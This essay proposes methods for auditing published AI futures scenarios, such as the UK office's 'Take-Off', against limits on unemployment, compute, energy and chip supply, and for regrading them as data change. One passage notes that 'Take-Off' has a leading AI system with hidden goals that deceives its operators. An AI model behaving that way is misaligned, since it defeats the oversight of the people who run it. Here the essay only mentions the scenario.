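Time is the first binding constraint. The leading systems arrive in January 2029 at the earliest, and the public gets them about six months later. That leaves 18 months for unemployment to rise by 3.5 to 7 points by the end of 2030, or six months if "by 2030" means the start of the year. The simplest fix is to move the date for the unemployment figure to the end of 2032. Unemployment would then rise by one to two points a year, close to the rate in Britain in the early 1980s.

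Moving the date wouldn't bring productivity within the UK's record. Growth would have to fall to well under 1% a year, close to the scenario the office calls "Transformation Economy", where lost wages cancel nearly all the gains from AI. Output per worker is a poor guide when machines do the work, but the row is still useful because readers who see only "post-war boom" would think the economy was growing in a familiar way.

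Several sentences can't be turned into a useful range. "Take-Off" doesn't specify whether the UK's AI runs on chips in Britain, so its demand on the British grid could be anything from zero to 2.8 GW. It also doesn't specify how many other countries lose jobs at the same rate. The rich countries of the OECD together employ about 20 times as many people as the UK, so if they all lost jobs at that rate, AI workers would need 1 million to 100 million H100e. The top of that range equals the whole world's stock at the end of 2027 in Dean's forecast, so compute could become the binding constraint. "Augmented Growth" is easier to check here because it specifies a bottleneck, with demand for AI outgrowing the electricity grid and data centres.

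### Who audits, and when

A scenario's authors know what they meant and can fix mistakes before anyone quotes them, but they also want the scenario to pass. A hostile critic wants it to fail, and an independent organisation needs time and money to do the check. The work can be split, with the authors filling in the first three columns of the table before publication and an outsider filling in the other five. The authors could reply to a grade but not change it.

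The audit should use the data available on the day of publication, by which time a slow project may be out of date. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025, after two years of chip sales had changed the starting point.

Authors could make an outsider's check easier by defining their terms. The Centre for Future Generations defines automated AI research as AI agents speeding up the whole process at least threefold, and job loss as a rise of at least five percentage points in US unemployment. Clear definitions also make errors easier to find. The centre defines a narrow US lead over China as less than a year in one place and as at least a year in another. It also left chip supply out of its nine core factors because it regarded chip supply as one of the causes of automated research. As a result, none of its combinations of factors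 depends directly on chip supply, and an audit would have to add it.

### Setting the ceilings

How far suppliers can respond depends on how long they take to build. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Thresholds* rates a scenario a strong concern if its 2030 nuclear capacity is below 270 or above 480 GW, or if its solar capacity is below 2,683 or above 10,896 GW. The upper limit is about 1.8 times the lower for nuclear but about four times for solar, because a nuclear plant that opens in 2030 is already under construction, while a developer can still plan a solar farm to open by then.

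AI audits need the same distinction. A leading-edge chip plant, like a nuclear plant, takes years to build, so the ceiling for the next four years is what companies have already started. Trailer-mounted turbines and batteries are more like solar panels, which can be added quickly. For those, the auditor should give one ceiling at today's prices and another at the prices AI companies would pay to open data centres a few months sooner. Beyond the lead time, lists of projects are no longer useful, and the auditor should switch to growth rates, as the Scenario Compass Initiative does from 2035.

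An auditor can still reach almost any grade by choosing the right assumptions. In the audit of "Take-Off", the 2008 recession makes the rise in unemployment look ordinary and the 1980s recession makes it unprecedented. There are a few ways to limit this:

- Use one published set of reference figures, such as watts per H100e, for every scenario, and give a reason for each. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Descriptions* does this for its thresholds.
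- When two baselines are defensible, use the one that favours the scenario. The Scenario Compass Initiative did so for 2020, when the pandemic distorted energy use.
- Let readers change the assumptions. Brutschin and colleagues put a tool online that recalculates the results for any thresholds.
- Report how far an assumption must move before the grade changes. In "Take-Off", AI workers stop being cheaper than people only if each needs more than about two to four H100e.

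### Rescoring later

The reference figures go out of date quickly, as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for US data centres did. The climate modellers handle this by publishing numbered editions, marking old ones as outdated and keeping them online. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* also offers a choice of versions.

For AI, a new edition every six months seems about right, since the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every seven months. Each changed grade should come with a reason, so that readers can tell whether a scenario improved because a turbine maker opened a factory or because the auditor had the wrong figure for existing turbines. The original grades should stay beside the new ones so that nobody can hide a mistaken grade. Once a prediction's date has passed, the auditor can score it against what happened.

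### Objections to auditing

A weak story can pass every row of the table, however rigorous the completed table looks. None of the six rows tests the most important claim in "Take-Off", that the leading AI system has hidden goals and deceives the people who run it. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives a similar warning about a formal method that checks whether a scenario's main factors support one another. Passing that check is necessary for a coherent storyline but doesn't guarantee one.

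This is a good reason not to add the grades up into a score. An audit should also list the claims it didn't test. Authors might respond to auditing by removing their numbers, since a scenario without numbers can't fail. Undetermined quantities therefore need to be as visible as failures, and a scenario with 20 of them shouldn't be treated as having passed.

Some authors would object that their scenarios were never forecasts. The Government Office for Science describes its stories as tools for exploring uncertainty, gives no probabilities and asks readers to suspend disbelief to some extent. Shell set a good precedent for this in the early 1970s, when its planners wrote one set of stories in which oil producers restricted supply and another in which growth continued. The exercise didn't require anyone to think an embargo was likely. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, Shell's leaders had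 already worked through the disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

But an audit can check the coherence that the office claims without measuring likelihood, and the result matters for policy. A welfare department would need emergency payments if unemployment rose by seven points in 18 months, but could retrain people if the rise took four years. The UK's health department has already adapted three of the scenarios for its own planning and asks, among other things, whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale. It can't answer that without some idea of how much computing the scenarios involve. The auditor shouldn't mark a scenario down on the grounds that the government would step in, because the office deliberately leaves out any response from the UK government.

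The objection that auditing favours conventional futures is harder to answer. Scenario planners want stories that challenge what an organisation expects, but most thresholds come from the past, so an author who wants a good grade will keep growth near the historical average. An industrial explosion would get "no precedent" in nearly every row, even if it were about to happen.

A flag doesn't rule a scenario out. The climate modellers describe developments beyond their thresholds as "not strictly impossible". The Scenario Compass Initiative hides scenarios that fail its checks against past data, but readers can choose to display them. "No precedent" should stay the mildest grade, and a policymaker might reasonably pick a scenario because it has several "no precedent" flags.

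Auditors should also set minimums. The climate thresholds flag scenarios with too little solar power in 2030 as well as those with too much. AI chips sold by the end of 2025 already need about 30 GW at full load, so a cautious scenario in which all the world's AI runs on 20 GW in 2030 would need a reason why owners had switched off so many of them.
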